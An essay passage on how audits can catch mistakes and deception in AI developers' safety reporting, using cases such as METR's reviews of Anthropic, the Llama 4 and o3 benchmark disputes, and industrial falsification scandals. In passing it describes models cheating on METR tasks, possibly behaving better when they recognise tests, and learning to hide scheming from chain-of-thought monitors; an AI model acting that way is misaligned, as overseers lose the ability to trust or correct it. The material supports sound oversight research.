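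These figures combine mistakes and deception, although an audit may be much better at catching mistakes. Suppose that, of the 100 misreported reports, 80 contain honest mistakes and 20 contain deliberate deception. If 30% of the mistaken reports and 90% of the deceptive ones pass, that is 24 mistaken reports and 18 deceptive ones. After a pass, the probability of misreporting falls from 10% to 4.7%, but the probability of deception is still 2%. A reader could reasonably trust the developer's competence more, but would have almost no new reason to trust its honesty.

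Deterrence would lower the starting probability of misreporting. If the prospect of an audit halved it to 5%, readers should have more confidence in every developer that expects an audit. Passing the weak audit in the second row would then lower the probability only slightly further, to 4.7%. Nearly all of the benefit would come from deterrence, which could weaken if staff learned that auditors rarely catch anyone.

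Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security. Given the numbers above, that could happen even if the auditor made no mistakes, because readers might take a pass as strong evidence about scores the auditor never tested.

### What the AI Assurance Levels would add

For each of their four AI Assurance Levels, Brundage and colleagues set out in January 2026 what an auditor could and could not detect:

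| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | Methods | Could detect | Could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Typically a few weeks; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API (a software connection), chain of thought, some non-public information, signed statements | The auditor's own capability tests, document review, interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
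| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; about $1 million or more | Deeper model access, samples of logs, records of computing use, safety cases, decision records, past incidents | Repeating a sample of the company's evaluations; interviews across departments | Sloppy safety practices; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked evaluation results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
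| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, ongoing; several million dollars a year | The internal workings of all models, detailed logs, safety-related messages, authority to examine anything of concern | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting; material misrepresentations; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties |
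| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access to systems, computing hardware and governance records | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs and selective disclosure, as far as the verification technology allows | Completely new ways of evading checks; compromised hardware supply chains; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools |

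Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They give one combined estimate for AAL-3 and AAL-4, so the table does not show how much more AAL-4 would cost.

A purely procedural audit is hard to place on this scale, because even at AAL-1 auditors run their own tests on the model. An auditor who only reads documents might learn more than an AAL-1 auditor about how the company makes decisions, but would be less likely to discover that a published score was wrong.

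In the biological-weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor might find the model surprisingly capable. But a high score on the auditor's own test would not prove that the developer misreported its score on a different one. An AAL-2 auditor might repeat the developer's evaluation and get a score close to 54%, which the developer would then have to explain. But the auditor repeats only a sample of the evaluations, and Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-2 auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

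At the higher levels, auditors no longer depend mainly on records the developer could rewrite unnoticed. An AAL-3 auditor would watch major decisions as they happened. At AAL-4, tamper-evident logs should make later changes visible, and several teams would check the evidence independently. The auditor would still rely on the monitoring equipment and its supply chain.

For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues also recommend safeguards against withheld information, such as accounting for computing use and sampling logs at random. They would have the auditor draw an adverse conclusion if a company refused access without an adequate reason. Otherwise a developer might do better by withholding a damaging record than by handing it over.

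The descriptions of what each level can detect are expert judgements, not measured detection rates. Brundage and colleagues drew on experience from financial auditing, safety-critical industries and arms control. They did not report trials in which someone planted false results and counted how many the auditors found, so nobody knows whether an AAL-2 audit belongs in the 90% or the 30% row of the Bayes table. Such trials could help settle this, at least for deceptions that the organisers thought to try.

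Some companies now give outside evaluators more access than Brundage and colleagues described for AAL-1. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the four groups may get access to model checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and may talk with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

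This overlaps with the access auditors would have at AAL-2 and, in places, AAL-3. But each evaluator has a specific assignment, while an AAL-3 auditor would have authority to examine any area of concern. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, the assignment that seems closest to checking reported results. As ITPro describes these assignments, none of the four evaluators is responsible for checking all of OpenAI's published scores against the underlying records.

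### The chemical and biological finding for Claude Mythos 5.1

A passed audit can leave the most important question open even if everyone is honest. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the company concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team could then design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

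Mythos 5.1 did well on both automated tests that Anthropic considered relevant to CB-2. In one, it predicted the properties of RNA sequences and designed new ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology, and Anthropic concluded that the model matched the best of them. In the other, the model predicted which modified virus shells would assemble correctly, and it beat Anthropic's benchmark using reasoning alone.

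Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient for deciding about CB-2, so it also relied on people who had worked with the model. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2, and no expert gave it a 4.

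In another exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests the model can make up for much of a team's missing expertise, at least on that task. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that specialists still had a modest edge, because they noticed technical details that the model missed.

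Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on weaknesses that reviewers saw in the model. It rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature and gave badly calibrated technical advice.

The margin may be thin, since Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and saw modest capability gains in Mythos 5.1.

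Outside critics who reviewed the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2. But they thought the decision depended too heavily on subjective evaluations by a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They were also highly concerned that, as far as the public record showed, Anthropic had not asked any third party to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities or check the company's reasoning about CB-2.

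A panel of three can easily miss a view held by a minority of experts. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of all qualified chemistry experts would have given the model the top rating. By the sampling formula, a random panel of three would include none of them about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). With ten experts, the chance would fall to 11%. The ratings of 0 and roughly 3 also suggest that experts differ a great deal, although those experts may have tried different scenarios.

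The critics also suspected that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability on the RNA task. People could spend up to three hours on it, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text that models process). Based on costs, the critics estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. That estimate is rough, since the wages and token price they quoted imply 6 to 15 times. In a separate test, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and reports from earlier attempts. Its scores improved on every measure, though the earlier reports may explain some of the improvement. A higher score would not have settled the question, because Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on the weaknesses that people had observed.

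A procedural auditor could confirm that Anthropic recruited the experts, fixed the rating scale in advance, recorded the ratings, and reached and published a decision. Anthropic could have taken all these steps whether or not the model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Its threshold depends on a judgement about what the model can do, and no required score settles it. A compliance auditor would also have to accept the threshold's current wording. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's earlier threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors develop novel weapons.

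Such an auditor could still find discrepancies in what a developer reports. In its summary of the results, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in that part of the system card on the final version of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it explains that the expert testers generally used an earlier version without safeguards. An auditor who compared the summary with the run logs should catch this easily.

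Judging whether the discrepancy matters would take expertise. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses behind its conclusion were more pronounced in the earlier version, so the experts may have underestimated the released model. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence, but it had seen similar weaknesses in the released version. It also restricted access to some biological capabilities as a precaution, which should make a mistaken decision less dangerous.

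Relying on expert judgement can be reasonable, because no automated test can yet show whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. But outsiders can do little to check that judgement from a system card. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that outsiders could clearly interpret the reported results of only one type of biological-risk evaluation, automatically graded benchmarks. For the other types, developers gave too little information to show what the measured performance meant. The critics of the Mythos 5.1 decision suggested that, at a minimum, a third party should see all the non-public data behind it, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion.

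METR (2026) similarly examined another part of Anthropic's safety case in its review of the February 2026 Risk Report: the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR had access to some non-public material and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the claim. It would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. METR agreed because of later evidence, including the results of its own evaluations.

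Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative response. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had carried out the survey and reported the results would have missed the weak design and the miscounted answer.

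## Missed steps and honest mistakes

A developer can break its own framework or publish a wrong result without meaning to. A team might run a required test late or forget it, or a manager might release a model before a specialist has approved the test plan. Testers might change their method halfway through without recording the change, or someone might type 31% into the system card when the log shows 37%. One team may give another false information about how it trained a model, which the second team then publishes in good faith.

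Procedure-focused audits are better suited to catching missed steps and honest mistakes than any other errors, because the evidence usually survives. Someone who forgets to get an approval has no reason to forge one, so the auditor finds it missing from the file. Similarly, a mistyped score doesn't match the log. Auditors have more difficulty detecting that one team has misinformed another, because every later document may repeat the false statement. They then have to check the statement with someone who knows the facts or against the system it describes.

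An auditor has a good chance of catching an honest mistake if the step left a trace, nobody has tampered with it, and the auditor reads beyond the first document that mentions the step.

### Anthropic's 2024 shortfalls

Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls of this kind in October 2024. It found them while rewriting its policy after the first year, when it reviewed how well it had followed the old version.

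| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | Where an auditor could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | The extra days let them improve elicitation | The dates of the two rounds |
| Staff replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy | The new tasks were a stronger test, and the policy was ambiguous about whether it needed amending too | The policy, read beside the test plan |
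| Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques | The internal Capability Report disclosed the gap, and the risk of badly underestimating the model was low | The Capability Report or the run logs |
| Testers in one domain did not design their evaluations to establish a required safety margin, the "6x scaling buffer" | Existing techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, so staff used observations and rough predictions | A missing calculation, if the auditor knew to ask for it |

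Almost any auditor would have caught the late evaluations, which were probably the least important of the four. An auditor would also have noticed the replaced tasks, but would have had to decide what an ambiguous rule required. The missing elicitation techniques mattered more. Staff had recorded this weakness in the Capability Report, so an auditor who could read the report would have found it without any technical investigation.

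The safety margin is the hardest case because no document looks wrong. An auditor who worked through the files Anthropic supplied might never have thought about it, but one who started from the list of commitments and asked for the evidence behind each would have found none for the safety margin.

Anthropic responded partly by amending its policy to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six and to acknowledge the problem with the margin. It also began to track gaps in elicitation systematically. Some of these changes look sensible, since a rushed evaluation can be worse than a late one. But an auditor applying the new policy would find fewer breaches even if the testing had stayed the same.

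The disclosure also lists only the shortfalls Anthropic noticed. No outsider is known to have checked the list, so there may have been others.

### How a follow-up question exposed a mistake about training

A less visible mistake became known in 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

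METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an exchange of about two months. Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It also let them talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

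METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, as it had with OpenAI for GPT-5. One was that training had not directly penalised the model for writing about scheming, deception or other misaligned behaviour in its chain of thought. This mattered because Anthropic's case relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If training penalises a model for writing "I could cheat here", the model may learn to cheat without writing it, and people or software monitoring its reasoning would then see less of it than they thought.

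Anthropic first indicated that the pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for more detail about how much there had been, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it might not have been negligible. The question exposed internal miscommunication about how the company's training methods might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic revised parts of its report and later published an account of how it had dealt with such pressure in three of its models.

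The correction also affected the review's conclusions. METR listed as a significant issue the possibility that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals without putting them into words, which it considered especially plausible if training had discouraged the model from expressing them. METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had completed the checklist would have found an answer and looked no further. The answer didn't look suspicious, and the people who wrote it presumably believed it. The mistake surfaced because the reviewers asked how much pressure there had been, and someone at Anthropic went back to find out.

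But the reviewers relied on Anthropic to investigate, and then to report something that weakened its own case. A developer that wanted to protect its first answer could have repeated it at greater length. Anthropic also had little to lose by being candid. It called the report an early pilot and said that no decision under its policy yet depended on it (Anthropic, 2025). A company's behavior is harder to predict when the same answer could delay a release.

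METR also tried to check the answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them, which is a good way to find discrepancies. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed the reviewers to contact other employees privately. By publication, the reviewers had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak evidence, and an employee who shared the same misunderstanding would have confirmed it.

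### A survey result that changed with each document

In early 2026, Anthropic needed to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of the company's junior researchers. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The company's sabotage report stated that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and surrounding software.

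METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) compared this sentence with the model's system card. According to the card, five of the 16 had originally answered differently. Three had thought such a replacement likely, and two already possible. Anthropic then contacted all five, who by the reviewers' account changed their answers. The reviewers concluded that the sentence somewhat overstated the survey's results.

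That account was wrong about one of the five. While preparing METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, the reviewers obtained the survey questions and more detail about the follow-up. The person whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as a "no" was one of the five. Anthropic wrote that this respondent "was clearly answering something different".

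The lowest probability option in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40% chance of a replacement would have counted among those who did not believe in it. The survey also asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but the company's report left out the word "modest", which made the finding sound slightly stronger than it was.

Each document thus corrected the one before it, but the reviewers saw summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, not the conversations themselves. METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, but thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form.

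An auditor with no expertise in AI could have found the missing answer in an afternoon by comparing records, provided they had the 16 original forms and the follow-up messages.

Anthropic's follow-up also introduced a bias, which can happen without any dishonesty. The company went back only to people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that understated the risk, nobody would have noticed. A developer that double-checks only its alarming results will tend to correct errors that overstate risk and miss those that understate it.

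Other mistakes came out in private correspondence during the March review. Anthropic had scanned the tasks it used in reinforcement learning for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, although staff had done a basic check and found that these tasks did not look more worrying than the rest. An auditor could probably have found that gap in a list of failed jobs.

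Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in SHADE-Arena, an experiment that tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than the published result suggested. The mistake was very likely honest, because it had made the model look more dangerous. The reviewers became slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

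### What METR judged and what it took on trust

These reviews went well beyond checking procedures. METR graded Anthropic's main claims on the rigour of the analysis and the adequacy of the information, and stated whether it agreed. In March, for example, it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It had two reasons, neither of which a compliance auditor would have had occasion to raise. The model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them, and METR had seen it cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of METR's own long software tasks.

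METR's reviews are unrepresentative of what a procedure-focused audit would find. METR's staff knew the subject and could question anything in the argument, yet they found some errors only at the second or third attempt. An auditor with a narrower assignment would probably have found fewer mistakes in the evidence. But such an auditor might do better on deadlines and approvals, which METR did not set out to check.

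Much of the benefit came through revision. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of which were new. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company wrote that it largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. In March 2026, Anthropic's revisions led the reviewers to remove another two significant issues and six minor ones.

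The reviewers still had to take much on trust. In 2025, they could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Anthropic used those estimates to argue that the new model was not dramatically more capable. METR also reported Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a breach of policy related to sabotage, but had no way to confirm it. In 2026, METR dropped or downgraded several criticisms because of what Anthropic told it privately.

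This approach is reasonable for a developer that wants to find its own mistakes, but it would not hold up against one trying to game the review. METR has been open about such limits. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, describes that exercise as "not designed to provide robust accountability".

### When a second reviewer checks the first

Nobody has re-examined the material behind METR's reviews, so the number of remaining mistakes is unknown. New York State auditors did a second review of this kind in a different setting, and the result was bad for the first reviewer.

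New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use an algorithmic tool to screen job candidates or assess staff for promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit of the tool each year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025.

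The city agency reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and identified one case of noncompliance. State auditors later examined the same set and identified at least 17 potential cases, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary of the Comptroller's findings by the law firm DLA Piper.

If all 17 were genuine, the agency had found about 6% of the violations. They were only "potential" violations, and the state auditors may have counted some doubtful cases. But even if only half were genuine, the agency had missed nearly nine in ten. Knowing that a company had passed the agency's review would have given job applicants very little extra reason to believe it was obeying the law.

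Both reviewers looked at the same posted audits, so the difference in their findings seems to come more from how they read the audits than from what they could access. The agency responsible for checking compliance had a formal workbook for these reviews but did not use it. It also did not consult the city's technology office, which could have advised on possible violations. A developer choosing an auditor should therefore ask how the auditor will document its work and whether anyone will review a sample of it.

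Besides reviewing documents, the state auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring algorithms, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. A reviewer who saw few complaints on file might have inferred that there were few problems to report. DLA Piper reports that the agency has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

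### Comparing entries with their originals

Clinical research offers a more precise measurement for the simplest kind of error. In a drug trial, hospital staff copy information from patients' medical records into standard forms, which researchers then analyse. Source data verification means comparing the forms with the medical records, entry by entry.

*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* reports such a check on a trial that tested 11 treatments during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of the funders requested the check after the parts of the trial testing those treatments had closed. The checkers verified some or all of the data for 333 of the 1,111 patients. They checked 340,532 entries and found errors in 1,234, or 0.36%.

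That is a low rate, and the paper's title suggests the researchers concluded that careful data collection leaves less for a later check to correct. Staff made mistakes in 1.3% of the entries on patients' health history but only 0.4% of those on the form they filled in every day. Overall, there was roughly one error for every eight forms. Whether that matters depends on which entries were wrong, since a mistaken date of death, unlike a mistaken middle initial, can affect a trial's conclusion.

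Nobody seems to have measured the same rate for system cards. If it were also 0.36%, a card with 200 figures would have about a 51% chance of containing at least one copying error (1 − 0.9964²⁰⁰). The true rate could be much lower, because software produces many of these figures, or higher, because staff often write system cards in a hurry before a release.

An auditor could find out with fairly little effort. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* concerns a British trial whose managers decided to verify every entry through site visits, even though it had 533 patients at 75 hospitals and clinics. A system card has far fewer numbers, so an auditor should be able to trace every important one back to its run log.

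The choice of what to verify can introduce the same bias as Anthropic's survey follow-up. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) describes a check on an ovarian cancer trial that had produced positive results, done so that a drug company could use the data to apply for marketing approval. Researchers have an obvious reason to verify a result they hope to use. An AI developer has more reason to recheck a high score on a dangerous-capability test than a low one, so an outside auditor should verify both.

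Even a complete check of this kind can only show that a copy matches its original. If a nurse misread a thermometer, the medical record and the trial form will agree on the wrong temperature. Similarly, a published score will match its log even if the scoring script was faulty, and only reperformance would expose that error.

### When the system keeps no record

Some honest mistakes also remove the evidence an auditor would use to find them. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not operate on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors gave feedback on the models, which left around 133 million exchanges unfiltered. The Next Web explains that a setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

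The contractors' traffic never reached the filters, so an auditor who asked for the filters' logs would have seen nothing unusual. Anthropic also missed the problem in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, because it did not consider the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. The raw transcripts survived, and when Anthropic eventually searched them with one of its models and had staff read the suspicious ones, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But it has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, and it now thinks undiscovered problems of this kind are more likely.

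An outside auditor might have found the gap earlier with a test like the New York auditors' calls. The auditor could have tried every route by which people reach the models, sending a harmless request that the filters should block, and seen which routes let it through. That would have required a complete list of routes, and an auditor who relied on the February report's list would have missed the contractors' platforms.

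## Falsified and misdescribed results

Falsification means deliberately inventing or altering a result or the record behind it. In the earlier hypothetical case, the model scored 54% on the biological-weapons evaluation and a manager published 31%. Someone who has falsified a result has a strong reason not to help an auditor find it, while people who have made an honest mistake usually will help.

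A misdescribed result is a real score that the developer attributes to the wrong model version, computing budget or test conditions. Suppose a model scored 31%, but the testers used a version from six weeks before release, or allowed one attempt per question where the system card reports ten. The score on the card matches the log, but it misleads readers about how the released model performs under the reported conditions.

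Misdescriptions can be deliberate or careless, and an outsider often can't tell which. In the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the wrong model version for the expert testing. The error looks careless, because the correct version appears a few pages later.

A check of records can miss both kinds of false report. A person who falsifies a score may also forge the records to match. A misdescribed score matches the records without forgery, because the run log, the approval and the system card all correctly list 31%. To catch the misdescription, the auditor has to check whether the tested model's identifier matches the released model's, and whether the settings in the log match those in the card.

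A procedure-focused auditor can make this comparison if the log contains a unique identifier. If the log contains only a product name, the comparison may be impossible, because a developer can use one name for many versions. Outsiders are in a worse position because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation.

### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

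The website LMArena ranks models by the votes of its visitors, who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it publicised a high LMArena score for one of them, Maverick. Visitors had voted on an unreleased version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version that anyone could download.

Meta mentioned in the small print of its announcement that the score came from an experimental chat version. Readers noticed within days, and people who had downloaded Maverick found that it wrote quite differently from the version on the leaderboard. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted model was customised. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

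Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one also performed well on LMArena. Briefly's *Yann LeCun* reports that many outside testers also tried to verify Meta's benchmark claims and got results that did not match the company's. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, blamed differences between the cloud services running the models, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. A badly configured service can lower a model's scores, so this could explain some of the gaps, but it would not explain why Meta had submitted an unreleased version to LMArena.

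Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by using different models for different tests, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

Reporting the best scores from different versions of a model as if they came from one can mislead readers even if every score is real. Suppose one version scores 80% on conversation and 50% on coding, while another scores 60% and 75%. A developer that reports the best score on each test would publish 80% and 75%, though neither version achieved both.

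LeCun was a senior insider, and his remarks make an honest mistake less likely. But he was leaving to launch his own startup and, according to The Decoder, gave a grim account of Meta's AI operation in the interview. In the quoted remarks, he did not name the benchmarks or the people who chose the versions. These accounts do not establish fraud, and the note in Meta's announcement is evidence against it, at least for the LMArena score.

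A compliance review of Meta's safety framework would probably have missed this, because a leaderboard that rewards pleasant conversation has little to do with catastrophic risk. An auditor whose scope included the leaderboard could have found the problem quickly by asking for the submitted model's identifier and checking whether that model had been released.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems by Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, could solve about 25% of them, far more than any other model at the time. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch tested the released model and, on 18 April 2025, published a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

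The two tests differed in at least three ways, the first of which was computing budget. A model can often solve more problems if it reasons for longer or makes more attempts, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that o3 got above 25% in "aggressive" settings of this kind. Dataconomy (2025) also reports that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower score that agreed with Epoch's later finding.

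The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested a version of o3 before its release, said that the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said OpenAI had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ from those in December. BusinessGhana reported both statements.

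Finally, Epoch noted that the two scores might cover different sets of problems, with 180 in a November 2024 edition and 290 in a February 2025 edition. This difference alone probably can't explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and the model failed every added problem, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%.

OpenAI's December claim may have been entirely accurate, but the company later released a different model under the same name, and people who remembered "o3 scores 25%" applied the figure to a product that could not achieve it. This confusion did not require a false statement, and none of the accounts establishes fraud. A developer could prevent it by rerunning every evaluation it has published under a model's name before releasing that model, or by stating clearly which version each score belongs to.

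The gap came to light because Epoch had the problems and was free to evaluate any model on them and publish what it found. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access raises a separate concern, since a developer that has the answers could train a model on them. The holdout set helps because, if a model did much better on the problems OpenAI could see than on equally hard ones it could not, Epoch would have reason to suspect that the model had learned the answers.

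Neither case shows how quickly a misreported safety result would be discovered. Meta and OpenAI both wanted high scores, and customers and rivals were able to test the claims and had reason to do so. A developer that wants to release its model would prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. Customers have no reason to complain that a product is less dangerous than they expected, and outsiders usually can't get the version without refusal training. The same misdescription could therefore go unnoticed for much longer in the biological-risk section of a system card.

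### Test data at Kobe Steel and Daihatsu

Japanese manufacturing provides better evidence on falsification that went on for years inside companies with formal quality controls. In 2017 Kobe Steel, which supplies metal for products such as cars, trains and air conditioners, disclosed that staff at many of its sites had altered inspection data so that products appeared to meet customers' specifications. Kobe Steel's *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee’s Investigation* (2018) confirmed that staff had also invented measurements for products that nobody had measured. The company said the cheating had begun in the 1970s, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

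Kobe Steel's *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017) describes several points at which staff could falsify results. In the aluminium and copper business, the people who collected the data could change them. The production or quality assurance departments could alter figures already in the computer system. Managers could request permission to change data, or grant it to themselves.

At seven sites in the aluminium and copper business, people from several departments took part in falsifying data for more than five years, even though quality assurance staff were supposed to provide an independent check. Some supervisors had falsified data earlier in their careers. An auditor who asked whether the quality department had signed off each batch could have found every signature in place.

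Some of the people involved believed the metal was good enough because customers had not complained. Some plants had also set internal standards stricter than their customers required, and staff altered the results for products that missed those standards. Similarly, staff at an AI developer who feel sure that a model is safe might treat an alarming score as a fault in the test and "correct" it without feeling that they have done anything wrong.

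Formal certification did not prevent this. One plant at the centre of the scandal, in Hatano, was certified under ISO 9001, a widely used quality management standard. Reuters' *Kobe Steel's Hatano plant to lose all JIS certifications* (2017) reports that the plant lost that certificate and its Japanese industrial certifications only after the scandal broke. Like the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 9001 covers a management system, and a certifier can approve the system while staff falsify results.

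Kobe Steel eventually exposed much of its falsification with a fairly simple check. It widened its audits after a subsidiary broke the industrial standards law in 2016. In 2017 it told its plants to compare a year of test reports with the underlying test data, and customers' specifications with the company's own testing instructions. It also told them to keep the departments that did the testing out of the inspection where possible. The aluminium and copper business started early and found the problem by the end of August.

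An AI auditor could do the equivalent by comparing system cards with raw run logs, but this works only if whoever changed the report left the logs unaltered.

Outside consultants had advised that the inspection's method was reasonable, but staff at one plant interfered with the work. Kobe Steel then handed the investigation to a committee of outside lawyers. In November 2017 the company reported no confirmed misconduct in its engineering business. By March 2018, after the lawyers had investigated, its list of misconduct included water analysis at an engineering subsidiary.

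The carmaker Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, said in April 2023 that it had discovered wrongly conducted tests after a whistleblower report, according to ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports that an independent committee then found 174 further irregularities across 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines. Some dated back to 1989, although Fortune (2023) reports that they became more numerous from 2014.

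The irregularities at Daihatsu included falsified results and false statements about test speeds. A false speed is a misdescription in the sense used here, since the measurement may be genuine even if the stated conditions are false. Stating that a model had 24 hours for a task when it had two would be a similar misdescription.

Falsification seems less likely to become an entrenched custom at frontier AI developers than at steel and car plants, which repeat the same tests for decades. Frontier developers are younger and change their tests constantly. But a developer might make only a handful of release decisions in a year, each based on a few scores, so someone would need to falsify very little, and perhaps only once. Physical products are also easier to investigate, because a customer who doubts a steel sheet can usually test it, while a developer may have replaced the model by the time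 anyone asks.

### Tips, audits and the fraud that nobody finds

Tips, like the one from the Daihatsu whistleblower, are the most common way organisations discover fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13%, and external audits only about 2%.

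External auditors were the first to find only 2% of the frauds, even though 83% of the victims had their financial statements externally audited. If all the frauds they found were at those organisations, external auditors were the first to find about one in 40 of the frauds there (2 ÷ 83 = 2.4%).

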